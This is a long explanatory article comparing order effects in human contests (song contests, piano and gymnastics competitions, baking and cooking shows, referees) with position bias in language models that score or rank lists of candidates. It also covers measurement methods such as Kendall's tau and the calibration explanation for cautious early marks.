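# Order effects in human contests and in language models that judge a list of candidates

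## What an order effect is, and how people and language models judge a field of candidates

An order effect is a change in a candidate's score or rank caused by when the candidate is judged, rather than by the candidate's quality. Researchers have looked for order effects in song contests, figure skating, piano competitions and oral exams, where judges assess candidates one after another. More recently, they have found them in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Developers now prompt LLMs to score or rank texts, other AI systems and people, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge.

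In the German edition of the television show *Come Dine With Me*, five hosts each cook one dinner from Monday to Friday, in random order. An even split over 210 weeks would give each weekday about 42 winners. *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) reports that the Monday host won much less often than the others.

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) gave three commercial LLMs the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled orders and asked them to accept or reject each one. They then fitted a statistical model to each judge's verdicts. The model for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that going first helps a proposal, whereas it hurts the German cook. Among six equally good proposals, the first has a 91% chance of acceptance, the second has a 42% chance, and the other four each have a chance slightly above 50%.

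Showing an order effect directly requires two judgments of the same candidates in different orders, which a jury can seldom provide. Researchers who study contests therefore rely on random draws. When the order is random, average quality evens out across slots over many contests, so a lasting gap in results between slots suggests an order effect. Laboratory experiments can hold the performance itself constant. Unkelbach and Memmert describe experiments in which some judges saw a videotaped oral exam first in a series of six and others saw the same tape fifth.

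To isolate an order effect, the other candidates must also stay the same. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, graded one correct answer to a school science question. The model graded the answer "correct" when it was alone. Among 24 other answers, it graded it "partially correct" in two random batches and "correct" in a third. The batches differed in the answer's position, the order of the other answers, and which other answers were included. Only the first two differences count as order effects, and shuffling a fixed list cannot reveal the effect of the third.

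### The formats

*Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) named two ways that human juries work. In step-by-step judging, as in figure skating, judges score each candidate before the next one appears. In end-of-sequence judging, they score all the candidates after the last one has appeared, which may burden their memory. The Eurovision Song Contest has used both. Bruine de Bruin suspects that judges form a first impression of each candidate on the spot under either procedure, which would make the two less distinct. In classical music competitions, as Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025) explain, one random draw fixes the order and the same jury hears everyone over several rounds, so a pianist who draws an early slot may keep an early slot in every round.

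LLM judges work in four main formats. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, set out three of them. In pointwise judging the prompt holds one candidate, and the model returns a score, say from 1 to 9. In pairwise judging it holds two, and the model scores both or names the better one; Wang and colleagues ran every pair twice, once in each order, and combined the results. In listwise ranking the prompt holds the whole field and the model returns a ranking. A shortened example:

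> Here are four replies to a customer's complaint, labelled A to D. Rank them from most to least helpful. Give only the letters.

A model might output `C > A > D > B`. Wang and colleagues' prompt for ranking seven chatbot answers told the model to avoid position bias, but this did not remove the bias. There was more of it when the prompt asked directly for the final list than when it asked for pairwise preferences first.

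The remaining format, batch scoring, also puts the whole field in one prompt but asks for a separate verdict on each candidate. A prompt in the style of Xie and Alanwar's would run:

> Compare each student's answer with the reference answer and mark it 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right). The answers are c0, c1, c2 and c3. Return the marks as JSON, one per answer.

The model outputs a line of structured text such as `{"c0": 2, "c1": 0, "c2": 1, "c3": 2}`. It writes the line from left to right, and each mark can depend on everything in the prompt and on the marks already written.

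What the judge has to go on differs a good deal from format to format. The table takes the third of seven candidates.

| Format | Available when the judge decides on candidate 3 | Prompts needed for seven candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step (people) | Candidates 1 to 3, and the verdicts on 1 and 2 | – |
| End-of-sequence (people) | All seven, from memory or notes | – |
| Pointwise | Candidate 3 alone | 7 |
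| Pairwise | Candidate 3 and one rival | 21, or 42 with both orders |
| Listwise ranking | All seven, in full | 1 |
| Batch scoring | All seven in full, and the verdicts on 1 and 2 | 1 |

In batch scoring, the model gives its verdicts one at a time, as in step-by-step judging, but it already has candidate 7 in its prompt when it marks candidate 1. A skating judge has not seen the later skaters when marking the first. Listwise ranking is closer to its human counterpart, end-of-sequence judging, though the model still has the text of every candidate available when it ranks them. The closest match to a skating panel would be a conversation that reveals one candidate per message and asks for a verdict each time. Xie and Alanwar caution that models may behave differently in that setup than with their single prompt.

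### Who uses LLM judges

Pairwise comparison by LLM judges has become a standard way to evaluate language models, according to *OSCAR* (2026), a study of how to combine such verdicts into a leaderboard. The order in which a judge sees two answers can change which model ranks first. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, a statistical fit that ignores position ranks claude-v1 first, but adding a term for position puts GPT-4 first, in line with human votes.

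Judges' rankings also affect how AI systems answer and how developers train them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) mentions best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the top-ranked one, and reward modelling, in which an AI's verdicts are used to train another model. In preference training, a common variant, the judge picks a better and a worse answer, and the new model learns from the pair. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the candidate answers ten times for a scorer without special training. On 65.4% of queries, its top choice was right in some orders and wrong in others, so the order determined what the new model would learn from.

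Other uses affect people more directly. Li and Ding describe an LLM judge that screens grant proposals and passes the promising ones to a panel. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) presents a system that ranks job applicants' résumés in a single list, for agencies that send employers a shortlist. Developers also use batch scoring to moderate comments and grade short answers.

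The main reason to put all the candidates in one prompt is cost, since the instructions need sending only once. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of text labelling in which batches of 25 to 100 items saved more than 80% of the token cost (providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word) and lost less than two points of accuracy. Du and Liu add that a model reading one résumé at a time cannot compare applicants with each other. These advantages are why order effects in long lists matter in practice, even though judging each candidate alone would avoid them.

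### A notation for scores

A simple sum is enough to keep the different influences apart:

observed score = quality + position effect + predecessor effect + noise

Quality here means the judge's own opinion with the influence of order averaged out, not true merit. Frohmann and colleagues define it as a candidate's mean score over all orders of the same list, and treat the remainder as the effect of order. In Li and Ding's terms, a judge with poor taste and no order effect has a validity problem but not a measurement problem.

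The position effect comes from a candidate's slot in the list. It is called a late-position advantage if it tends to rise along the list and an early-position advantage if it tends to fall. The predecessor effect comes from the previous candidate, or from the verdict on it. Contrast pushes the current verdict away from the previous one, so a candidate does worse after a strong one, and assimilation pulls the two verdicts together. Noise is the part of a verdict that would change if the same judge saw the same candidates in the same order again. For an LLM judge, noise can be small but not zero. Xie and Alanwar always took the model's most likely output, but changing how the computer grouped the prompts for processing still altered 0.5–2.1% of decisions on their two harder tasks.

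The sum simplifies in two ways. First, a position effect can differ between candidates. Judges who avoid extreme marks early in a series, a pattern Unkelbach and Memmert call a calibration effect, mark strong early candidates down and weak ones up. Second, when the verdict is yes or no, the terms can't be added as percentages because the total could exceed 100. Li and Ding therefore add them on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. They include terms for the first slot, the previous verdict, and how strict the judge is in that batch.

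For Claude Haiku 4.5, being in the first slot raises the log-odds of acceptance by 1.88, and coming right after an acceptance lowers them by 1.06. That penalty reduces a 50% chance of acceptance to 26%, but a 90% chance only to 76%. Together, the two effects account for the odd profile in the opening example. The first proposal gets the bonus. The second nearly always follows an acceptance, so it nearly always gets the penalty, while later proposals get it about half the time.

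Leaving out a position term distorts the estimate of a judge's sensitivity as well as the candidates' scores. Sensitivity means how closely the judge's verdicts track real differences between candidates. *OSCAR* gives a pairwise example in which the judge's true sensitivity is 1. As the position effect grows from zero to 4 on the log-odds scale, the sensitivity estimated without a position term falls to 0.08. The judge would seem barely able to tell the candidates apart, even though it does respond to differences in quality.

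### Two ways to measure an order effect

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings of the same candidates agree. Suppose an LLM judge ranks four essays W, X, Y, Z, and after a shuffle of the prompt ranks them X, W, Y, Z. Of the six pairs of essays, five (WY, WZ, XY, XZ and YZ) stand in the same order both times, and one (WX) has flipped. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of flipped pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If the shuffle had swapped Y and Z instead, tau would also be 0.67, but the winner would have stayed the same. Tau can therefore be fairly high even when first place, usually the most important position, has changed.

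Without ties, the share of flipped pairs is (1 − tau) / 2. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had language models rank films and books for a recommender system, showing each list in 20 random orders. For one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, tau between two rankings of the same 25 films averaged 0.64, so on average about 55 of the 300 pairs flipped from one shuffle to the next.

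Tau shows how unstable a ranking is, but not which input positions it favors. To measure that, Bito and colleagues use top-k exposure by input position, the probability that a candidate in a given slot of the prompt ends up among the top k. If order made no difference, every slot in a list of K candidates would have an exposure of k/K, which is 20% for a top five chosen from 25 films. In their experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, early slots had lower exposure than later ones. The same idea works for the bottom of the ranking. In preliminary tests for *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), two models ranked texts by humor, and the text shown first finished last in 39% of one model's rankings and 67% of the other's.

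The two measures can disagree because flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, the judges favoured the first of two answers only mildly on average, but kept the same verdict after the answers were swapped in just 64.8% of comparisons. Du and Liu distinguish position bias from token bias, a model's preference for a label such as "A" regardless of which candidate has it. If the first candidate is always labelled "A", researchers cannot tell the two biases apart.

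### How a jury and a model differ

Some explanations of human order effects have no obvious counterpart in a model. A jury tires over a long afternoon but an LLM judge does not, although models tend to make less use of documents in the middle of a long input. A juror who scores all the contestants at the end also has to remember the first pianist from hours earlier, while a model ranking a list still has the first text in its prompt.

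The two also differ in what they know about later candidates. A step-by-step judge must leave room for someone better or worse, and Unkelbach and Memmert attribute the calibration effect to that anticipation. Listwise ranking and batch scoring present all the candidates at once, so there are no later candidates to anticipate.

In human contests, an order effect can come from the performers as well as the judges. The Friday host on *Come Dine With Me* has had four evenings to see what the rivals served. Gymnastics coaches, who expect higher marks late in the order, send out their best athlete last. Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First*, a magazine report on Bruine de Bruin's work, says that the advantage of going late may come partly from how people perform and need not mean that judges are doing their job badly. An essay in a prompt is the same text wherever it appears, so if its score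 changes with the order, the change comes from the judging.

The last difference matters most for what follows. A jury that hears the same pianists again remembers them, but a fresh call to a model carries over nothing from the previous one unless the developer puts it in the prompt. Li and Ding could therefore collect 200 fresh verdicts on each proposal from each judge, which no contest organiser could do with a human jury. But each judge's 200 verdicts reflect one model's preferences, so they are not equivalent to the verdicts of 200 independent jurors. If that model misjudges a proposal in every order, averaging will preserve the mistake. Trying every order of a long list is also impractical, since even seven candidates can be arranged in 5,040 ways.

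Whether the human findings carry over to LLM judges is therefore three questions: whether an order effect exists at all, whether it has the same direction and shape, and whether the same remedies work. A yes to one is little evidence of a yes to the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favours the first slot, the reverse of the effect in the cooking show, while the model that Li and Ding fitted to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has an almost flat profile across slots.

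The remedy for an order effect depends on its cause as well as its direction. Bruine de Bruin points out that a random draw gives every contestant an equal chance of a good slot but does not remove the order effect. With a model, a developer can repeat the judgment in many random orders and average the results. Unkelbach and Memmert suggest that juries wait to give marks until they have seen every contestant, so that they don't have to guess the range of performances. A model that ranks a complete list already has every candidate in its input, but the rankings from Llama-3.2-3B still favoured the later slots.

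## Do later performers score higher? The evidence from human contests

Most published studies of human contests find that people who perform later get better results. That pattern alone is weak evidence that performing late helps, because strong performers often go late for reasons unrelated to judging. In figure skating, the skaters who did best in the first round go last in the second. Gymnastics coaches usually order a team from weakest to strongest. Producers have set Eurovision's running order since 2013, and *Eurovision's Running Order Bias Is Real and Unavoidable* (Robertson, 2023) suggests that they may give a song a late slot because its reputation grew during rehearsals.

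Performers also adapt to their place in the order. A gymnast who goes last knows what score wins a medal and can take a risk or play safe, while the opener has seen nobody. The gap between late and early slots therefore has three possible sources:

late average − early average = difference in ability + difference in performance on the day + difference in judging

Only the last term is an order effect in the strict sense.

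### What a random draw settles

A random draw evens out ability over many contests, but in any one contest the later performers can still be much stronger or weaker than the earlier ones. Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, compared gymnasts' qualifying ranks with their slots in 180 finals with a randomly drawn order. Kendall's tau between the two averaged 0.00, but in single finals it ranged from −0.87 to 0.64. The −0.87 comes from the women's vault at the 2012 Olympics, where the draw happened to place the finalists in nearly perfect order from weakest to strongest. A late advantage in one final, or in a handful, may therefore be due only to the luck of the draw.

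Drawing lots for the order doesn't stop a performer's slot from affecting how well they perform. If going first makes a pianist nervous and they play badly, a low mark is correct. Live contests with a drawn order can therefore show that the slot affects scores, but they can't show whether it changes the judging or the playing.

The rules of a contest can also favour late slots. In *Immortal Songs 2*, a Korean television show, singers appear in random order and the winner of each round stays on to face the next singer. If both singers had an equal chance in every round, the last singer would win half of all shows and the second-to-last a quarter, even with fair voters. According to *How people vote in contests* (2021), the newcomer's chance in each round was 0.5. This is a little odd, since a singer who has already beaten someone should be stronger than average and win more than half the time.

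### Piano competitions

Economists have repeatedly studied the Queen Elisabeth Competition, a prestigious classical music contest in Brussels. Two finalists play each night for six nights, in an order drawn by lot. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that the final ranking depended on the night, especially for pianists. Those who played first were less likely to finish near the top, and those who played on the fifth night were more likely to.

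Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, covered the piano and violin editions from 1956 to 1999. Musicians did better later in the week, and the second to play on a given night did better than the first. Playing on the closing night instead of the opening night raised a musician's rank by about one place.

In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003) used the draw for performance order to test whether a pianist's rank in a competition affects their later career. Pianists who rank high go on to better careers, but that could be because they are better pianists. The draw can raise or lower a pianist's rank without changing their ability, so any career difference that follows from the slot must come from the rank. Using eleven consecutive piano competitions, they found that rank does affect later success, which means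 an early slot can reduce the work a pianist gets long after the competition.

These studies overlap heavily. They all use competitions held between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the piano finals in that period included only about 140 pianists. The competition keeps individual jurors' marks secret, so researchers can't see how the verdicts formed. Later finalists may also do better because the orchestra accompanying them improves over the week, rather than because of biased judging.

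Japan's largest piano competition provides far more data. Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Does Order Distort Evaluation?*, analysed about 390,000 entries from 2004 to 2022. A computer sets the order, and players learn their slot only on the day. In the preliminary round, five judges mark each performance out of ten as soon as it ends. They know players only by number and may change earlier marks.

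The first player scored 0.117 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) lower than those who played eleventh or later. This disadvantage was mostly limited to the first three slots, and playing last brought no added benefit. The disadvantage was roughly twice as large or more in fields of nine players or fewer, and it was also larger in the most advanced classes.

Such a loss doesn't change the result for most players, but it can for those near the pass mark. If one of the five judges changes a mark by 0.1, the average moves by 0.02 points, which is enough to decide a borderline case. Asakawa and colleagues found that the loss in the first two slots was significantly larger than that.

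Nerves about going first could still explain some of this. Asakawa and colleagues argue against that explanation by citing earlier research in which judges assessed written documents and academic papers. Order still mattered there, even though the writers didn't know when their work would be judged.

### Song contests and figure skating

Bruine de Bruin found that Eurovision ratings rose with position in the running order, whether judges scored each act right after it performed or scored all the acts at the end. Scores at the World and European figure skating championships also rose with position, in a roughly straight line.

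In skating, officials draw the order of the first round at random, but the first-round results determine the order of the second, so a late advantage in the second round could exist only because better skaters perform later. A larger follow-up in 2006 compared scores in both rounds with the first-round draw and found that skaters who drew a late slot scored better in both. Since a better first-round score brings a later slot in the second round, a lucky draw may well help a skater in both rounds, although the second-round gain could also come from confidence or from what judges remember of the first.

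*Expert Judgment versus Public Opinion* (Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra, 2003) gives a clearer estimate of the size of the Eurovision effect. It covers the 758 entries in the 41 contests from 1957 to 1997, all decided by juries, and estimates how final rank depended on running order after allowing for the country, the host and the type of act. In a field of 20, the last song finished about 2.3 places higher than a song near the beginning. For comparison, representing the United Kingdom was worth 5.5 places in those years.

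The first song was an exception and did as well as the last, but the second song had no such advantage. A study that fitted only a straight line through the running order would have missed this.

Haan and colleagues also asked whether order influences experts less than the public. They compared 70 national finals, the contests in which countries choose their Eurovision entry. Viewers voted by phone in 26 of them and expert juries decided the rest. Order influenced the viewers more than the juries. When viewers voted on eleven songs, the last finished about 2.5 places higher than the first.

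Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, object that countries that let viewers choose may differ in other ways from countries that appoint a jury. They therefore used the Eurovision finals of 2009 to 2012, in which juries and viewers voted on the same 101 songs and organisers still drew the order by lot. The correlation between a later slot and a better rank was 0.14 for juries and 0.21 for viewers. The jury correlation could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two, so this fairer comparison does not support the claim that experts are less sensitive to order.

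Phone votes are also harder to interpret because the audience grows during the evening. Robertson cites Spanish viewing figures for the 2022 final, when over three million more people watched the closing act than the opening one. Late songs can collect more votes simply because more people have seen them.

New Wave, an international contest for young pop singers, avoids this difficulty. Organisers draw the order by lot, and 10 to 15 judges each hold up a score immediately after every performance. In 576 results from 2005 to 2016, moving from the first slot to the last improved a singer's rank by 18.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, or almost two places in a field of eleven. The effect was about the same on all three days. It was still 16.1 points when every opening singer was left out, so position mattered throughout the order, not just in the first slot.

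Some of the New Wave effect comes from one unusual year, 2013, when the correlation between a later slot and a better rank was 0.62. Without that year, the overall correlation falls from 0.19 to 0.15. Even with 2013 included, order accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ranks. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya also concede that later singers may have watched the earlier ones and tried harder.

The *Idol* television contests deserve less weight. Rotthoff's *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* (2020) summarizes a 2010 study by Page and Page, which reported that the last singer had an advantage and that singers in the middle, particularly those nearer the beginning, did worst. But television producers have an audience to keep, and Unkelbach and Memmert raise the possibility that they put the best singers last.

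### Gymnastics

Researchers have repeatedly tested for a late-position advantage in gymnastics using new tournaments, and it has held up less well there than in music. One early positive result came from the 2004 Olympics, where the order was not random. Gymnastics has since split its scoring between two panels, which helps researchers. One panel scores the difficulty of the routine, and the other scores its execution, starting from ten and deducting for errors.

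Joustra and colleagues collected 862 men's and 572 women's routines from single-apparatus finals at 18 major gymnastics tournaments between 2009 and 2017. These finals normally have eight gymnasts, and the rules require a draw for the starting order. Women's execution scores rose by 0.044 standard deviations with each later slot. Men's rose by 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero.

For women, each later slot adds 0.01 to 0.03 points. Under the rules introduced in 2017, gold and bronze on the women's floor differed by 0.35 points on average, so going three or four slots later would close about a tenth of that gap. A hundredth of a point can sometimes decide a medal. In the beam final at the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor and Aly Raisman tied for third, and Raisman took the bronze because her execution score was higher. Ponor had performed second and Raisman last.

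Women's difficulty scores did not change with the order, so late performers were not attempting harder routines, though they may have performed their routines more cleanly. Joustra and colleagues can't tell whether the gymnasts or the judges cause the effect. They note that judges have more room for opinion in women's gymnastics, because a gymnast can lose up to one point for artistry on the beam and up to two on the floor, and men's gymnastics has no equivalent. If these artistry deductions explain the effect, it should be strongest on the beam and floor, but they did not test those two apparatus separately.

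The difference between women and men could also plausibly be due to chance, since the two slopes differ by 0.038, only about 1.6 times the uncertainty in that difference. With both groups pooled, the effect is 0.021 per slot and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

Rotthoff found no reliable advantage for later gymnasts in 1,239 routines from the 2013 World Championships. Later gymnasts did get higher execution scores, but the effect was no longer significant after adjusting for the difficulty of the routine. Rotthoff describes the order as entirely random, but Joustra and colleagues argue that coaches could still choose positions in the qualifying round, where some gymnasts also hold back. The change after adjustment fits their argument. If the order were truly random, difficulty should be unrelated to position, unless gymnasts changed their routines on the day,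 and adjusting for it should make little difference.

The most recent study, *Start order and medal outcomes* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026), covers 580 appearances in men's finals at three Olympics and nine World Championships between 2013 and 2024. Start order had no significant relationship with final rank on any of the six apparatus, though early starters tended to place slightly better on four of them.

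Pommel horse was a partial exception. Gymnasts in the second half of the order won medals in 23 of 49 attempts, compared with 13 of 48 in the first half, and their execution scores averaged 8.41, compared with 8.07. Total scores did not differ significantly between the two halves. With six apparatus and several measures for each, one or two results like this can easily occur by chance.

Warm-up rules could also make scores differ between slots without any bias in the judging. In most of these competitions, finalists could not warm up on the competition apparatus, and the first gymnast had to begin as soon as the introductions were over. Newer rules let each half of the field warm up just before it competes, but only three of the twelve competitions used them.

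Five of the twelve also appear in the data of Joustra and colleagues, so the two null results for men are not fully independent. Still, a large advantage for late performers in men's finals would be hard to reconcile with either result. For women, one good dataset shows a modest effect.

### Holding the performance fixed

A 1978 experiment used videotape to isolate the effect of order on judges, since gymnasts on tape cannot respond to their position. Ten certified gymnastics judges scored routines from a 1977 American college championship in two sessions 48 hours apart. In the first session, 20 gymnasts appeared first in their team's order and another 20 appeared fifth. For the second session, the experimenters edited the tapes so that the two groups swapped places. The judges gave the same routines significantly higher scores in fifth position than in first.

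Nothing about the gymnasts had changed, so the difference came from the judging. The experimenters suggested that judges know how coaches arrange a team and expect each routine to be better than the last. If they are right, the result depends on a convention these judges had learned, and judges used to seeing the best gymnast first might show the reverse. The result is strong evidence that position can change a verdict, but weaker evidence that late candidates generally benefit.

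From 2014 to 2022, the same national jurors, who were music professionals, ranked the songs in a Eurovision semi-final and again in the final a few days later. Robertson used this to check whether qualifying songs that moved to a later slot also moved up in the rankings. In 2014, Malta opened its semi-final and appeared late in the final. Among the ten qualifiers, one British juror ranked it seventh in the semi-final and third in the final. Greece moved to a much earlier slot and fell from third to seventh on the same juror's list.

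Robertson combined the jurors' rankings for each of 16 semi-finals and calculated the correlation between the change in slot and the change in rank. Ten of the correlations were positive and six negative, with an average of about 0.21, which is just statistically significant. The effect was small, with only four of 160 songs moving by more than one place overall. Jurors were also inconsistent for reasons other than order, since only six in all those years ranked the qualifiers identically both times.

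This design controls for the song and the juror but not completely for the performance, because the acts sang again for the final. The order also wasn't random. A singer's better-than-expected semi-final might have led producers to choose a later slot and jurors to raise their ranking. Robertson mentions this possibility, which makes the result suggestive at best.

*The Great British Bake Off* provides a cleaner test. In each episode's technical challenge, all the contestants bake the same dish and place it at a randomly assigned spot on a table. The judges, who don't know who baked what, taste along the table in a fixed direction and then rank every dish from worst to best. The bakers have finished by then, so the tasting order can't affect their baking by making them nervous or letting them see what they have to beat.

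*Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges favoured the first dish in the results of 14 British seasons. The blog post *Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* (2025) quotes the size of the effect: the first dish was 14 to 15 percentage points more likely than later ones to finish in the top half, and it gained about one place when there were ten dishes. Order made no significant difference among the later dishes.

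The last dish had no advantage, although the researchers had expected one. Stumm reports in *Sweetest of Studies* that one of them had wondered whether the last dish might suffer because the judges were full, but there was no sign of that. If dishes deteriorate while they wait, scores should decline gradually along the table rather than favor only the first dish. The first-dish advantage also appeared in 13 seasons from six other English-speaking countries, so a quirk of the British judges is unlikely to explain it.

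Of the human contests here, this one is most like an LLM judge's listwise ranking. The candidates are finished objects, and the judges know all of them before committing to a complete ranking. The main difference is that the judges taste one dish at a time and have to rely on memory.

The result is also the reverse of the pattern on *Come Dine With Me*, where the Monday host is at a disadvantage. The two shows have little in common except food. On *Come Dine With Me*, later hosts can respond to what their rivals served, and those rivals judge them.

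### A prediction for LLM judges

Results from a Japanese comedy show rule out the idea that late candidates gain in step-by-step judging and early ones in end-of-sequence judging. Ten acts drew their order by lot, and 100 viewers voted yes or no straight after each one. The same blog post reports that the first act's vote share was about 9.3% higher than that of the acts in the middle, and the last act's was 3.1% higher. Going first raised the chance of finishing in the top five by about 20%.

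Osaka Metropolitan University's *Is it advantageous to be first?* (2025), a summary of the research, suggests that the first act tends to get a default verdict, which helps when many contestants win. Half of the comedians did. But 35 to 45% of the players in the Japanese piano competition's preliminary rounds go through in most classes, which is not much less, and there the first player loses. The number of winners can hardly be the whole explanation. With the comedy show included, both directions occur under both procedures:

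| | Late slots do better, or early slots do worse | The first slot does better |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step judging | Eurovision (some years), figure skating, New Wave, women's gymnastics, Japanese piano competition | Japanese comedy show |
| End-of-sequence judging | Eurovision (most years) | *The Great British Bake Off* |

The left-hand column has more entries, but most are live performances, where some of the gain may come from the performers themselves. That part of the gain should disappear when the candidates are texts in a prompt. There is still reason to expect some order effect from an LLM judge, because position changed verdicts in the videotape experiment and in the Bake Off, where the judged object could not respond to its position. The effect can also be too small to detect, as in men's gymnastics.

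The human evidence is clearer about the shape of the order effect than about its direction. In the piano competition, the comedy show and the Bake Off, most of the effect is in the first slot or the first few. At Eurovision, ranks improve along the running order, except for the opening song. New Wave is the main evidence for a steady slope. A study of LLM judges should therefore estimate the first slot separately, because a straight line fitted to the whole list could hide a large effect there. The effects in song contests and the Bake Off are about one or two places in a field of ten, which matters mostly when candidates are close.

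The human contests support only weak predictions about which positions a model will favour. When a model gives each candidate a separate verdict in sequence, the first few should score slightly lower, as in the piano competition. When it reads a finished list and ranks it, the first candidate should do slightly better, as in the Bake Off. Two models described earlier did the opposite. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the first slot when giving separate verdicts, and Llama-3.2-3B favoured later slots when ranking whole lists.

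## Why judges hold back at the start of a series

In the Japanese piano competition, most of the order effect was in the first three slots. Unkelbach and Memmert suggest that the start of a series might differ because judges begin without a settled idea of what each mark means, and avoid the top and bottom of the scale until they have one.

Every judge needs a rule for turning a performance into a mark. A stopwatch supplies the rule for a sprint, but an oral examiner has to work one out. To know what deserves an A, the examiner needs some idea of how good and how bad the day's students will be, but has heard none of them when the first exam begins. Unkelbach and Memmert call the process of settling on a rule "calibration", and add that judges want their marks to be consistent with one another.

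### An examiner's first two students

Suppose the grades are A, B, C, D and F, and the first student answers very well. If the examiner gives an A and the second student is clearly better, there is no higher grade left. Both get an A for very different performances. If the first student had got a B, the second could have had the A.

The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale. If the first student does badly and gets an F, the examiner must also fail every later student who does about as badly, or else treat equal performances differently. If the second student is far worse, both get an F, whereas giving the first student a D would have left a lower grade for the second.

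An examiner who gives the first student a B, C or D can grade the second consistently, because there is still a higher grade for better work and a lower one for worse work. After an A, the examiner has no higher grade to give, and after an F, no lower one.

This reasoning is awkward because holding back can itself make an examiner inconsistent, as when an afternoon student does as well as the first one but gets an A. Perhaps examiners don't notice because they have seen several students in between, or perhaps they mind it less than having no higher grade left for a better student.

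### Compressed marks

An examiner who holds back gives early candidates marks that are too close to the middle of the scale. A simple formula shows what follows from that:

early mark = midpoint + c × (usual mark − midpoint)

Early in a series, a judge gives a mark that is c times as far from the middle of the scale as the usual mark, which is what the same candidate would get later. The number c is between 0 and 1 and rises to 1 as the judge settles on a rule for marking. On a scale of 1 to 5 with c at 0.75, a performance that would later get a 5 gets 4.5, one that would get a 1 gets 1.5, and a 3 stays a 3. Going first therefore lowers the marks of good candidates and raises those of poor ones.

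The average mark for the first slot may not change. If candidates usually average 3, the first slot also averages 3. In a strong field that usually averages 4, the first-slot average falls to 3.75, which looks like a late-position advantage. In a weak field that averages 2, it rises to 2.25, an early-position advantage. Prestigious contests attract strong performers, so calibration is compatible with the late-position advantages found in many of them. But average marks can't confirm that calibration is the cause, so a study has to follow good and poor candidates separately.

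Winning *Come Dine With Me* takes high marks, so Monday hosts would win less often if guests avoided extreme marks while still calibrating their scale. They would also win less often if guests were generally biased against the first dinner. If calibration is the cause, Monday hosts should also finish last less often than the others. Unkelbach and Memmert give figures only for the winners, which are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

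The piano competition is harder to explain by calibration. Its judges could change earlier marks, which should have removed much of the worry about running out of room on the scale, but the first player was still at a disadvantage.

### When the effect should be stronger

Unkelbach and Memmert expect the effect to depend on uncertainty, the length of the series and the consequences of the verdict. Without uncertainty there should be no effect. A foul that no referee could overlook should get a card even in the first minute, and a student who answers everything quickly and correctly should get an A at any point in the series. Experts have a better idea of the range than novices, but they may also care more about consistency, so it is harder to predict whether they are less affected.

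They argue that the first candidate is less likely to belong at an extreme when more candidates follow. That is true if the examiner keeps the A for the best student of the day, since the first of two students is the best half the time and the first of twenty only one time in twenty. But if an A means the top 5% of all students, the first student has a 5% chance of deserving one however many follow.

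The risk of a clash grows with the length of the series. If each later student has a 5% chance of clearly outdoing the first, the chance that at least one does is zero with a single student, 30% in a series of eight and 62% in a series of twenty. A referee could in principle treat a whole career as one series, but Unkelbach and Memmert think people go by obvious units such as a match or a competition.

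High stakes should also make judges more careful, but some effect should remain even when little depends on the verdict, because people find inconsistency unpleasant in itself.

### Yellow cards

The idea that judges hold back at the start began with soccer. Over 1,836 matches in Germany's top league, referees showed far fewer yellow cards in the first 15 minutes than later. But play may be calmer at the start, and some offences can't occur early. For example, a referee can punish a player for persistent fouling only after several fouls. *Persistent Infringement and Delay Fouls May Inflate Decision Calibration Effect* (Bernhardt, 2019) also found fewer early cards, in a database of over 5,900 yellow and red cards, but showed that offences of this kind exaggerate the gap.

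Unkelbach and Memmert avoided these problems in an experiment with German referees. The referees watched ten filmed fouls, which experts had chosen because each had about a 50% chance of justifying a yellow card. Half judged the fouls as a series, in the order of a match, while the other half judged each foul on its own, in random order. The first group gave a yellow card in 36.4% of cases and the second in 47.3%, a difference of about one card in every ten fouls.

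Treating the fouls as a series made referees more cautious, but it isn't clear that calibration was the reason. A referee following a match may withhold a card to keep the game calm. The referees could also only choose between a card and no card, so the results could reflect either compression or leniency.

### One performance or eight

A better test varies only what judges expect. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments* (Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach, 2012), 41 people judged the same gymnastics performance as "bad", "average" or "good". Of these, 21 expected to judge only that performance and 20 expected to judge eight. Nobody had seen any other performance when they gave their verdict.

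Expecting more performances was enough to make judges avoid the extreme categories, "bad" and "good", more often. Of the judges who expected one performance, 57% chose an extreme category (42.9% "bad" and 14.3% "good"). Of those who expected eight, 25% did (20% "bad" and 5% "good").

Those percentages represent 12 of 21 judges in one group and 5 of 20 in the other. One or two different answers would have made the result inconclusive. The evidence for caution at the top of the scale is especially weak, because only three judges in one group and one in the other chose "good".

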